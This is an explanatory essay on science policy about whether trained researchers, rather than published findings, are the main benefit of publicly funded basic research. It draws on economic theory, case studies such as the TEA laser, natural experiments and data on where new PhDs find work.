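# Trained people as the main product of basic research funding

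## What does it mean to say that trained people are the main product of basic research?

Basic research aims to understand something, with no particular application in view. Most of it happens in universities and public institutes, and governments fund a large part of it, although companies spend far more on research and development as a whole. American companies spend about $700 billion a year, more than three times as much as government and higher education together, according to *Science*, a report to the president from the director of the White House science office (Kratsios, 2026). The usual argument for public funding is that basic research leads to discoveries, which researchers publish and other people later turn into medicines, machines and industries.

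Some science-policy researchers think basic research repays society mainly through the people who learn to do it, who carry their skills into companies, hospitals, government departments and other laboratories. The papers they publish count for less. This view affects which projects a funder should choose. If papers are the product, a project deserves money in proportion to the likely value of its results, but if trained people are the product, a project whose results nobody ever uses may still have been worth funding, as long as it taught people to do something valuable that they could not do before.

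### Why governments pay: knowledge as a public good

The modern economic case for public funding dates from two papers, by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Both had ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute where a group studied the economics of research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why competing firms would produce less of it than society should want.

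Three problems discourage firms from investing in research. First, a firm cannot predict what its research will yield, and it cannot insure itself against failure because insurance would give it less reason to succeed. Second, information costs the same to discover whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, and it costs very little to pass on. The efficient price is therefore close to zero, but a price of zero gives nobody a reason to do the research. Third, the discoverer can hardly control who uses the discovery. Any buyer can copy it, and a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, when he no longer needs to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagined somebody finding that a certain metal resists heat. To be rewarded in full, the finder would have to collect payment from everyone who used the metal for that reason, from the next inventor, whom the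 discovery had prompted to test related metals, and from the people who benefited from whatever that inventor found.

Basic research suffers most, because its output is used only as an input to other research. Arrow concluded that government, or another body not governed by profit and loss, has to finance it.

Nelson's 1959 paper contains an argument for the same conclusion. Suppose that basic research costs no more in a university than in a company laboratory, and that a discovery is worth the same to society wherever it is made. A profit-seeking company will fund research until the last dollar spent brings in just a dollar of revenue. But society gains more from the discovery than the company collects, so that last dollar was worth more than a dollar to society. If companies do some basic research, then, the country should be doing more. Nelson granted that the proof is not conclusive,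 because basic research is not a uniform commodity. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still stood by most of what he had written. He wrote in the abstract that basic research makes later inventions possible, and that the findings belong in the public domain because nobody can predict which inventions will follow and the range is often large.

In this account, the product of basic research is codified knowledge, meaning knowledge written down so that others can use it. It is a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. People hardly appear in the account, though Arrow did observe that staff who change employers spread information, and he called the good fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident" from the economy's point of view.

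A trained chemist is not a public good, because she can work for only one employer at a time. The employer pays for her skill, so much of the return on her training reaches her as salary. Economists call such skill human capital, an asset that yields returns to its holder over time. If trained people are the main product of basic research, the argument that research needs a subsidy because its findings can be freely copied no longer justifies the subsidy by itself, a problem that advocates of this view do not always address. The case has to rest on spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay (colleagues who learn from her, patients who use her drug), or on some obstacle that stops students from paying for their own training.

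### The linear model and its critics

The public-good argument fits a simple model of innovation, the linear model. Funding pays for research that yields written findings, engineers turn the findings into technology, companies turn the technology into products, and the public ends up richer or healthier. If the model were right, one could in principle add up the benefits and compare them with the original spending.

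In *The benefits from publicly funded research*, a review from the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex, Martin and Tang (2007) criticize the view that research leads step by step to economic benefits. Demand for new products drives innovation at least as much as new science does, and each step also needs things besides research, such as market research, trial and error, or better management. Findings cross borders, so one country may benefit from research that another funded. Benefits can take decades to appear, and by then nobody can say what fraction to credit to the original grant, which economists call the attribution problem. This problem remains when the output is a person. A physicist's contribution to a company twenty years after her doctorate owes something to the doctorate and a good deal to her experience since.

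While studying the transistor, Nelson found a case that reversed the linear model, with technology raising the scientific question. William Shockley and his team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realized that the physics was incomplete, and the theory he then worked out won him a Nobel Prize. Even the federal government has now dropped the linear model, which Kratsios says was already a simplification in 1945.

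The remaining SPRU criticism of the linear model concerns trained people. In that model, all the results of research are on paper. Martin and Tang held that tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, is "equally important". They were summarising some twenty years of work by others, including Nathan Rosenberg, Keith Pavitt and Diana Hicks.

### From Bush to "talent not technology"

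Interest in training scientists is older than the economics of basic research. In November 1944 President Roosevelt put four questions to Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and the fourth was how to discover and develop scientific talent in American youth. Bush's reply, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, led to the creation of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It includes a chapter called "Renewal of our Scientific Talent" and an appendix of some sixty pages from a committee on the subject (NSF, 2023 reissue). Bush called basic research scientific capital, and wrote that increasing it first required plenty of men and women trained in science, because "upon them depends both the creation of new knowledge and its application".

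The original case for funding basic research included an argument about trained people, but it differed somewhat from the modern one. Bush wanted trained people because science and its uses required them. He proposed to get them through scholarships and fellowships, whose holders would join a national science reserve that the government could call on in a crisis. Someone could accept all of this and still think a research grant is worth making only for its results.

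The modern version took shape when economists of innovation began to ask what companies get from universities. Pavitt (1991), in *What makes basic research economically useful?*, argued that the market-failure approach had distracted economists from how science helps technology. He thought they had paid too much attention to the few fields whose findings have direct applications and too little to the much larger number whose skills contribute to most technologies. On this view, a field's value depends less on the content of its papers, and a subject with no applications in sight can still matter to industry if companies hire the people who studied it.

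SPRU then reviewed the evidence several times, beginning with a report by Ben Martin and colleagues in 1996. In *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, Salter and Martin (2001) divided the literature into statistical studies of large datasets, surveys and case studies, and the benefits into six forms. They concluded that the weight of each form varies with the scientific field, the technology and the industry, and that no simple model of the benefits is possible. They also said that the market-failure argument needed extending to cover forms of benefit other than information. According to the note on the paper's entry in the Sussex repository, which Martin deposited, it had a dramatic effect on policy-makers, who came to think of the benefit as "talent not technology", a stronger claim than any in the abstract.

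### The seven channels

By 2007 the list had grown to seven, which Martin and Tang called exploitation channels. A channel here is any route by which research spending benefits the wider economy or society.

| Channel | Example from Martin and Tang |
|---|---|
| Stock of useful knowledge | Companies build on published findings: public research accounts for three-quarters of the scientific papers that US industrial patents cite |
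| Skilled graduates and researchers | University scientists move into biotechnology companies and take their expertise with them |
| Instruments and methods | Industry took up the scanning electron microscope, ion implantation and superconducting magnets |
| Networks and social interaction | A company researcher with good links to a public laboratory can reach that laboratory's contacts around the world |
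| Problem-solving capacity | Scientists who leave for industry mostly bring ways of tackling complex problems, and less often the latest theory |
| New firms | IDMoS, a spin-off from the University of Dundee, built a system for detecting early tooth decay and raised about £5 million when it went public in 2004 |
| Social knowledge | Governments run their economies with the help of censuses, national statistics and economic models |

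The two authors' statements about skilled graduates are not entirely consistent. They wrote that many studies suggest recruiting graduates is the most important way firms benefit from basic research, and cited five published between 1974 and 2003. In their conclusions they found "much evidence" that trained people matter more to industry than new knowledge that goes directly into a product. But a few lines later they said that a formal, rigorous comparison of the channels is not possible because some are much harder to measure than others. In their discussion of the linear model, they gave tacit knowledge only the same importance as codified knowledge. The fair reading is that the studies they knew favoured trained people as the main benefit, but that they did not think those studies could settle the question.

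This evidence concerns firms, and a firm's ranking of what it gets from universities may not match the ranking for society, which also gains from vaccines and weather forecasts. The "graduates" in Martin and Tang's account are also mostly ordinary graduates, taught by lecturers who also did research. Martin and Tang noted that researchers with doctorates or postdoctoral experience carry far more knowledge, but there are fewer of them. A company's enthusiasm for its new engineering graduates is therefore much stronger evidence for the value of universities than for the value of the research grants that paid for part of the lecturers' time.

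The channels also overlap, which makes it hard to say how many of them should count as trained people. Companies gain problem-solving capacity largely by hiring problem-solvers, spin-off companies are formed by researchers and students who leave with what they know, and networks consist of people. Depending on whether these three are counted along with recruitment, trained people account for either four of the seven channels or only one.

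Even written findings are useful only if someone can understand and apply them. Companies that profit from published science generally do some research themselves, which gives them absorptive capacity, the ability to find, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. When a company needs both a paper and someone able to read it, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit, so it is meaningless to credit 60 per cent of the benefit to one and 40 per cent to the other. It is possible, however, to answer the narrower question of how much more society would gain from one additional trained person than from one additional finding.

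Writers on this subject also use "basic" more loosely than the definition suggests. Hughes and Martin (2012), in *Enhancing Impact*, reported a survey of British academics in which only 21 per cent of research council-funded work was pure basic research, while 35 per cent sought understanding with a use in mind. Results for publicly funded research in general therefore cover a good deal of work that had an intended use from the start.

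### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that trained people are what basic research produces may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that **trained people are one channel** among several through which research brings benefits. It requires only that some people acquire skills through research and then use them to somebody's benefit elsewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. Sampat (2011), in *The Impact of Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research*, listed the labour market as a channel beside publications, conferences and informal networks, since public agencies help to train doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who then join private firms. The Economics Observatory's *How can public investment in research improve UK economic performance?*, which reissues a report that Britain's research councils commissioned around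 2010, describes highly trained people as a "second core 'product'" of universities alongside new knowledge. The councils were facing budget cuts at the time and had good reason to list as many products as they could, but the claim does not depend on their report.

The claim that trained people are the largest channel is much harder to show. It requires a common measure of value for papers, people, instruments and the other channels, and a rule for handling overlaps. Estimates of the total return are not enough. Martin and Tang cited returns on public research and development of between 20 and 50 per cent a year, but a grant pays for both a paper and the doctoral student who worked on it, so the total cannot be split between them without further information.

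The claim also requires a comparison with what the trainees would have done otherwise. People who go into research were often able and determined beforehand, and would have done useful work in any case, so only the value added by training should count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctoral project yields a paper worth 30 to society and a graduate whose later work is worth 120. Without the comparison, people account for 80 per cent of the benefit. If the same person would have done work worth 100 without the doctorate, the training added only 20, and the share falls to 40 per cent. The paper's value needs the same adjustment, since another laboratory might have published the result a year later. The American economist Edwin Mansfield made a similar comparison for research results by asking company research managers which of their innovations would have been impossible, or seriously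 late, without recent academic work. They said about 10 per cent. An employer's satisfaction with its PhD recruits does not provide this comparison for people, because it does not show what the recruits would have done without the doctorate.

The last claim is that **trained people are nearly the only channel**. Defending it would require showing that published results have almost no effect without people who understand them, and that instruments, patents and spin-off companies are either minor channels or really work through people. The SPRU reviews do not support this. Martin and Tang counted new knowledge among the main channels, and the patent citations in their first row suggest that companies draw on what public researchers write, although a citation does not prove that anyone relied on the paper.

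None of the three would by itself justify government funding of research as a way to train people, because a scholarship or a job in industry might train them more cheaply.

### The case of post-AGI problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It might speed up research, including research on AI itself, so much that decades of progress happen in years, which is called an intelligence explosion. Post-AGI problems are those that would arise during or after such a period, such as the legal status of digital minds or claims on resources in space. Research on them is speculative because they have not yet arisen and may arise in another form or not at all. Any particular finding may therefore turn out to be useless, but one reason people give for funding the work anyway is that it would produce experts who are ready when the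 problems come. What is known about basic research may or may not justify funding speculative research mainly for that reason. The answer depends on which of the three claims is true and whether that claim still holds for post-AGI problems.

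## Why would knowledge travel better in people than in papers?

A company that could learn everything it needed from published research would have little reason to hire the people who did it. So if trained people carry much of the benefit of basic research, they must have something that a careful reader of their papers would not get. Writers on the subject point to tacit knowledge, general problem-solving skill, command of instruments and methods, contacts with other researchers, and the ability to make sense of what strangers publish. Most of these appear in the case of British physicists who tried to copy a Canadian laser in the early 1970s.

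### Copying the TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. This was difficult because, at all but very low pressures, an electric current tends to collapse into an arc instead of passing evenly through the gas. Nobody else had got much past half an atmosphere when, early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. Its builders used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser instead of along it. It became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and equipment that any laser laboratory would have, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

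The sociologist Harry Collins studied how the skill of building a TEA laser had spread. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. The case suited him because a laboratory's success in getting its laser to work was a clear test of whether the knowledge had arrived.

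Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the twelve links through which the technique spread, four involved someone moving for a long period as a visiting fellow, student or temporary worker. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

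Some of what the written instructions left out was simple. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described a heavy capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there. People who had only the circuit diagram, which shows how the parts connect but not how far apart they should be, naturally put it on the bench. The connecting lead was then too long, and its inductance (a resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high for the laser to work.

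The electrodes caused a different problem. One laboratory supplied others with equations for their shape, and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that believed this could not make the electrodes at all, and Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked. The equations did not help a reader who did not know how much error the laser would tolerate.

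The experts did not fully understand their own machine either. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant. A scientist from the original Canadian laboratory could see this only because of his previous experience. Visits often failed for this reason, and the visitors had to come back or telephone. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

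However, scientists could have written down some of what was missing from the papers and chose not to. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists in university laboratories, who saw other laboratories as rivals, would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. One scientist said he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A funder can deal with this secrecy by demanding fuller publication, but it cannot make scientists write down knowledge they do not realize they have. Collins did not try to measure how much of the difficulty came from secrecy and how much from tacit knowledge.

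Written instructions also improve with time. During Collins's study, a journal printed an unusually detailed guide to one version of the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Two Canadian firms were already making TEA lasers, and a British laboratory that had failed to build one bought one. Once a method is established, much of what its inventors knew is written into manuals or built into products.

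Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, some twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurements in 1999. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached Western scientists.

Collins admitted that the TEA laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument. The field was new, so scientists had not picked up the relevant skills as students, and the work was experimental, so he could see the skills in the apparatus. He believed that all knowledge has a tacit part, even algebra. A teacher can teach a pupil to solve equations in a particular week by giving rules, but no one can name the week in which the pupil learned to use symbols. This argument is philosophical, and there is less evidence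 for it in theoretical fields. In surveys, theoretical scientists tend to say they learn little outside formal channels. Collins replied that people may not notice where their tacit knowledge comes from, which is plausible but makes the claim hard to test.

### Skills that move from one problem to another

Knowing how to build one kind of laser is useful only to people who want that laser. A more general argument for training people is that research teaches them skills they can apply to problems nobody had thought of when they were students.

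Blomfield (2023), in *Hiring for Knowledge or Skills*, distinguished what scientists know about a topic from what they can do. One economist might know only labour economics but have a wide range of methods, while another might apply a single method to labour, health and development. A scale from specialist to generalist would put both in the middle, although the first can tackle more kinds of project within her subject and has more methods she could use in other fields.

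Blomfield then followed stem-cell scientists who moved between universities and companies. They took up new scientific concepts at a higher rate after moving to industry, and those who later returned to universities fell back to about their earlier rate, which suggests that the employer caused the increase. Before moving, these scientists had also used a wider range of tools and techniques than those who stayed, but had not worked on a wider range of diseases or parts of the body, so companies seem to have been choosing people for their methods. Similarly, in an earlier survey that Blomfield cites, research managers in many cases rated techniques from academic science as at least as important as specific findings.

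This is good evidence that companies want research skills, but weaker evidence that academic research gave people those skills. Versatile people may seek out varied methods, and would perhaps have been versatile in any job. The survey answer is also ambiguous, because companies can learn some techniques from a manual or buy them with an instrument, as the British laboratory did with its laser.

### Contacts

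Researchers also know other researchers, and this mattered a great deal in the TEA laser case. Nearly all the links Collins traced involved some connection besides the laser. In six cases the two laboratories had exchanged information before, and in five more their members knew each other directly or indirectly. One North American link existed because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the other laboratory. The only link that began with a letter to strangers was shaky until the laboratory that sent the letter began sending students to the other.

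The Scottish laboratory in the study had no special friends in England and got its information from America. Its contacts there had done their doctorates in the same group under the same supervisor eight or ten years before, and were "still one of our family". A doctorate gave people contacts they could still call a decade later, about a problem that had not existed when they were students.

Contacts do not guarantee help, though. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who had something to offer in return, and the British universities hardly helped each other. Some did not know that others were working on the same problem, but Collins found that telling them made no difference. The universities got most of their help from a government defence laboratory that was far enough ahead not to be threatened by them. A newly hired researcher can probably make introductions for her employer,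 but an employer with nothing to offer in return may not gain much from them.

### Being able to use what others publish

American businesses spent over $22 billion on basic research in 2015, according to *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017). This is odd if published knowledge is a public good, because they could have read other people's results for almost nothing. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal proposed absorptive capacity as the explanation in 1989 and developed the idea the next year. They argued that outside knowledge is costly to use, and that a firm can use it only if it does research itself. Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that not everyone can use published knowledge. Firms need prior knowledge to find the right result, judge whether it is sound and fit it to a purpose, so they do some basic research partly to keep up with their fields.

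A firm's absorptive capacity consists largely of its scientists. A chemical company's first competent chemist, who can tell a promising catalyst paper from a mistaken one, may be worth more to it than any single discovery. Her value supports the claim that trained people are one channel for knowledge, and perhaps a necessary one, but she still needs papers worth reading, which counts against the claim that they are nearly the only channel.

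Several studies fit the theory. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, for example, found that companies that do research themselves are much more likely to be the first to use a piece of public science in a patent. Being first matters because the average private return from using public science is small, and the first user does better. This does not prove that the research caused the early use, since companies with good scientists would probably do more of both.

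There is also evidence that absorbing outside knowledge is not the main reason firms do research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer examined 4,736 American listed companies between 1980 and 2006 and counted how often patents cited the companies' scientific papers. Companies published more when their own patents cited their papers and less when close rivals' patents did. One citation from a company's own patents had about as much effect as four from rivals' patents, in the opposite direction. A company that did research mainly to follow other people's work would have little reason to care whether its own inventors used its papers. Arora and colleagues concluded that firms do research mostly to support their own inventions. This finding concerns motives, though, and a company can gain absorptive capacity from research it does for other reasons.

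### Expelled chemists, bombed buildings and sudden deaths

Case studies show how knowledge can fail to travel on paper, but they are of little use for judging how much this matters overall. Comparing places with and without good scientists does not help either, because good scientists choose promising places. Economists have therefore looked for events that relocated or removed scientists for reasons unrelated to their research.

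In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university staff, whom it did not consider Aryan. The order reached Austria after the annexation of 1938. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, most of them Jewish, and 26 of these went on to work in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) asked whether Americans then invented more in the émigrés' fields. They studied the 166 technology classes in which any of the 535 had held an American patent between 1920 and 1970. They compared the 60 classes in which émigrés had patents with the other 106, counting only patents by American inventors and excluding the émigrés' own.

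American patents in the émigrés' classes nearly doubled after 1933, from 149 to 287 per class and year, while those in the other classes rose from 218 to 249. After adjusting for factors such as the age of each technology, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés increased patenting by 31 per cent. They suspected that this was too low, because antisemitism had kept many émigrés out of the most promising fields. DuPont, for example, turned away the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. They therefore predicted the émigrés' fields from the patents that dismissed chemists had held before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing a field to suit America, and got a second estimate of 71 per cent.

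The two groups of classes did not diverge before 1933. The gap between them then grew slowly and was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the émigrés were retiring. The timing is less certain than the average effect, because many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant when Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue its earlier trend.

Chemists in both groups held American patents, which any American could read, but the émigrés' arrival still made a difference, mostly through newcomers. Americans who had been patenting before 1933 did not become more productive, but about 35 per cent more inventors entered the émigrés' fields than the other fields, and three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most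 of them in the émigrés' fields.

This is roughly what one would expect if the émigrés were training people, but also if a famous professor made a subject fashionable and money followed. Patent records cannot distinguish between these explanations. The arrival of experts also does not always help. When Soviet mathematicians came to America after the collapse of the Soviet Union, established American mathematicians in their fields published less, perhaps because they were competing for the same journal pages and jobs.

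German universities lost scientists to dismissals in the 1930s and buildings to bombing in the Second World War. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the two losses. Losing 10 per cent of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the universities recovered.

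The fourfold difference does not show that a funder gets four times as much from spending on people, because a tenth of the scientists may be worth much more than a tenth of the buildings. The buildings were also fairly easy to replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, accept Waldinger's result for ordinary laboratories and basic equipment but point out that research also needs equipment that nobody sells.

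Waldinger's other studies, which Moser and colleagues summarise, show how the damage came about. The professors who remained in Germany published no less after their colleagues had gone, but doctoral students did worse, at least in mathematics, and the departments later hired weaker people. If this is right, professors matter more to their students and successors than to their colleagues. That fits the idea of trained people as a product better than any figure for a department's total output does.

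The sudden deaths of scientists provide a similar test without the politics. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still active. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors on medical school faculties, and matched nearly all of them to similar researchers whose eminent collaborators had not died. The co-authors' output of papers, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent. The fall became clear three or four years after the death, and output showed no sign of recovering.

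Most of these people had not been working closely with the scientist who died, and on average they had last written a paper together about nine years before the death. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the survivors did worse because they had lost a patron, but co-authors of scientists with connections to grant committees did no worse than others. The loss was greater for co-authors whose research was close in subject to the dead scientist's, and the team concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. The average star had left 139 papers, so the survivors were worse off even with the written record. The loss was not large, at 5 to 8 per cent, and part of it must be the new ideas the scientist would have had.

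Together, the three studies establish that people are a channel for knowledge and that, in scientific research, the written record does not fully replace them. They do not show that people are the largest channel, because each measures what happens when a person comes or goes while the papers stay, and none measures what happens when the papers vanish and the people stay. Their outcomes are patents and papers rather than better medicines or higher incomes.

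They are also studies of the wrong people for many purposes. The émigré chemists were on average 45 years old in 1933, and Azoulay's 112 came from a list of about 5 per cent of American medical scientists. Azoulay and colleagues say they studied fellow faculty members, not trainees. Moser and colleagues looked up 34 younger chemists who had moved to America, aged 30 on average, and found them active in the same fields, but did not estimate what they had added. A professor with twenty years of discoveries combines unusual talent, training and experience, so the loss caused by his absence is very weak evidence of what a typical new PhD contributes, and no evidence of how much of that the doctorate added.

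### Where people should matter most

One can test these mechanisms by comparing fields. If they are right, trained people should be most valuable in new and experimental fields, where methods are hard to write down, and less valuable as manuals improve and companies begin to sell the equipment. Other things being equal, an employer should value a doctorate in a two-year-old technique more than one in a technique that every supplier's handbook covers.

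People should also matter more, relative to papers, to employers with few researchers of their own. A company with no laboratory gets almost nothing from the literature until it hires someone who understands it, or until AI systems can do that job, whereas a company with a large laboratory can already read the literature, and one more PhD improves its reading only slightly. Arora and four co-authors, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?*, report that companies behind the technological frontier seem unable to use outside ideas unless these come as people or inventions.

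This second prediction has a limit. The laboratories that copied the TEA laser already had oscilloscopes, detectors and physicists, and those with more relevant expertise tended to need fewer visits. Collins has since argued, in a book that Taber (2013) reviewed, that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community and not to any one member. A single PhD in a company without equipment or colleagues may therefore be unable to do much of what she could do in the laboratory that trained her. Hiring probably helps most when an employer does enough research to use a new person's knowledge but doesn't already have that knowledge.

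## Where do research-trained people go, and what is their training worth?

People trained in research can bring their skills to the wider economy only if some of them work there. Universities have records of which students their grants pay, and governments have records of people's employers and salaries. For a long time these records were not linked, so there was little evidence about where grant-funded students ended up.

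### From the research grant to the next payroll

In *Wrapping it up in a person*, Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues (2015) joined the records for eight large public universities in and around the American Midwest, including Michigan, Wisconsin and Ohio State. The title comes from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that the best way to send knowledge is to wrap it up in a person.

Universities charge researchers' time to particular grants, so their payrolls show which graduate students worked on funded research. The team matched these students to their dissertations, which gave their fields, and to US Census Bureau data, which gave their later American employers and earnings. This left 3,197 people who earned doctorates between 2009 and 2011 and then took a job at another institution. The table shows the percentage working in each sector in the year after they left, alongside the figures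 for American workers in general.

| | Companies that do research | Other companies | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New doctorates | 17.0 | 21.7 | 57.1 | 4.1 |
| All US workers | 10.8 | 75.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| New doctorates in this sector who stayed in the state | 16.6 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 25.8 |

Almost 39 per cent of the group went into industry, but more than half of these joined companies that do no research of their own. If the theory of absorptive capacity is right, such companies should find it harder to use what a new researcher knows, although some were presumably engineering consultancies and similar firms that sell expertise. Most of the group stayed in universities, many probably as postdocs, some of whom will have moved to industry after the study ended.

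The doctorate recipients tended to join large employers that paid well. The median workplace that hired them had 1,084 employees, compared with 73 for all American workplaces and 341 for those of companies that do research. It paid over $90,000 per worker, compared with about $33,000 and $61,000 respectively. The recipients were 4 to 19 times as likely as American workers generally to work in pharmaceutical manufacturing, semiconductors or computer systems design, and few worked in restaurants or grocery stores.

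About 22 per cent stayed in the state where they had studied, and 13 per cent stayed within 50 miles of the university. Of those who left the state, 19 per cent went to California, which has 12 per cent of the US population. The people who joined research companies were the least likely to stay, so a state that funds research to supply its own high-technology firms with trained people will see most of them leave. Moves between states matter less to a national government, but Zolas and colleagues could not follow anyone who left the country.

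Pay varied by field. A year after the doctorate, mathematicians and computer scientists, counted as one group, earned more than $65,000 on average, and so did engineers. Biologists earned $36,000, perhaps because so many took postdoctoral posts. Among those who went into industry, mathematicians and computer scientists earned almost $90,000 and engineers almost $80,000.

Zolas and colleagues warned that their analyses "are designed to be descriptive and do not demonstrate causation". They compared doctorate recipients with the whole American workforce, most of whom never considered a doctorate. Somebody able to finish a doctorate in engineering would probably have found a job with a large, well-paying employer anyway. A funder needs a comparison between students supported by grants and students who earned doctorates without them, which the study did not make. The study is good evidence that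 trained people are one channel, since it shows them moving in large numbers to companies that could use their skills. It does not support the stronger claims, because it did not try to measure the value of the papers from the same grants.

### How much depends on the field

*A Tale of Two Fields?* (Jiang, Staudt and Weinberg, 2023), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, extended this work to 24 universities that account for more than a third of federally funded academic research. The researchers linked 12,450 people who earned doctorates between 2004 and 2015 to the tax forms on which American employers report pay. In the first year, 46.6 per cent worked in what the paper calls industry (which includes government and non-profit organisations), 40.2 per cent were postdocs and 13.3 per cent had faculty jobs. The records did not distinguish postdocs from faculty, so the researchers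 inferred the difference from pay, which partly explains why the average pay for postdocs was so low, at $36,130.

They also examined whether the jobs were related to the doctorates. They compared the words in each dissertation's title and abstract with those in American patents, giving more weight to rare words, and kept the thousand most similar patents. They then looked up which industries owned those patents. This gave each dissertation a score for every industry, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical wording. The results below are for people from seven of the eleven fields who went into industry.

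| Field | Share entering industry | Pay in year 1 | Pay in year 3 | Match between dissertation and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38% | $105,400 | $146,700 | 0.21 |
| Engineering | 67% | $98,520 | $124,100 | 0.28 |
| Physics | 46% | $81,800 | $101,100 | 0.23 |
| Chemistry | 52% | $74,530 | $89,630 | 0.21 |
| Social sciences | 23% | $73,090 | $82,840 | 0.17 |
| Ecology and environment | 28% | $59,200 | $66,480 | 0.17 |
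| Biology | 33% | $58,170 | $78,040 | 0.18 |

Three years after the doctorate, mathematicians in industry earned nearly twice as much as biologists on average, but the averages are higher than what a typical person earned. The standard deviation of third-year pay in industry was $129,500, larger than the mean of $105,300, so a few very high salaries must have pulled the mean up.

A closer match with the industry went with modestly higher pay. Among people in the same field, a match one standard deviation closer went with about 3.4 per cent more pay in the first year and 5 per cent more in the third. Jiang and colleagues cautioned that the match may not have caused the difference, because people who find a well-matched job may have other qualities that employers pay for.

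They also sorted the people in industry by whether their match was above average for their field and whether their industry paid its graduates well. Adding up the rounded counts, about 2,500 had a good match in a well-paying industry, and about 2,200 had a poor match in a well-paying industry. The two groups often worked in the same industries, such as contract research, custom programming and engineering services. Another 840 or so had a poor match in a low-paying industry, where the most common employers were temporary-help agencies, facilities services and employee-leasing firms. (An agency might of course have been supplying a chemist to a laboratory.)

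The 2,200 people who worked in a well-paying industry that was a poor match for their dissertation matter most for the claim about trained people. If research teaches general skills, one would expect to see people earning good money in work unrelated to their dissertation. Jiang and colleagues thought these people were probably using their specialised training, and gave the example of physicists who use their mathematics and programming on Wall Street. But they might have earned good money without a doctorate because they were clever and hard-working, and one can't tell from the tax records which explanation is right.

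### Subjects with no use in sight

A doctorate on an applied problem may be valuable because of what the student learns about that problem. Someone who spends five years on battery chemistry gains knowledge of batteries that a car company wants. Training on problems that may never arise cannot provide this kind of knowledge, so its value would have to come almost entirely from general skills. The closest thing to a test of that value is how people do after training in subjects far from any application.

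At first sight, physics and mathematics do well on this test. Physicists in industry earned more than chemists, although chemistry has a large industry of its own, and physics came first or second in all three versions of the overall ranking that Jiang and colleagues compiled from academic and industrial jobs. Biology, despite its uses in medicine, came last in all three, which Jiang and colleagues attributed partly to an oversupply of biologists. A field's nearness to application evidently does not determine whether its training pays.

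Field labels are a poor guide to how remote the research was, though. A doctorate in physics may be about the early universe or about semiconductors. Physicists had the second-best match with the patents of the industries they joined, which suggests that many had worked on topics that already interested companies. Mathematics and physics may also attract people whom employers would pay well even without a doctorate. Some speculative questions, such as what legal rights a digital mind should have, are closer to the social sciences and humanities. Social scientists were the least likely to enter industry, at 23 per cent, and Jiang and colleagues did not include the humanities.

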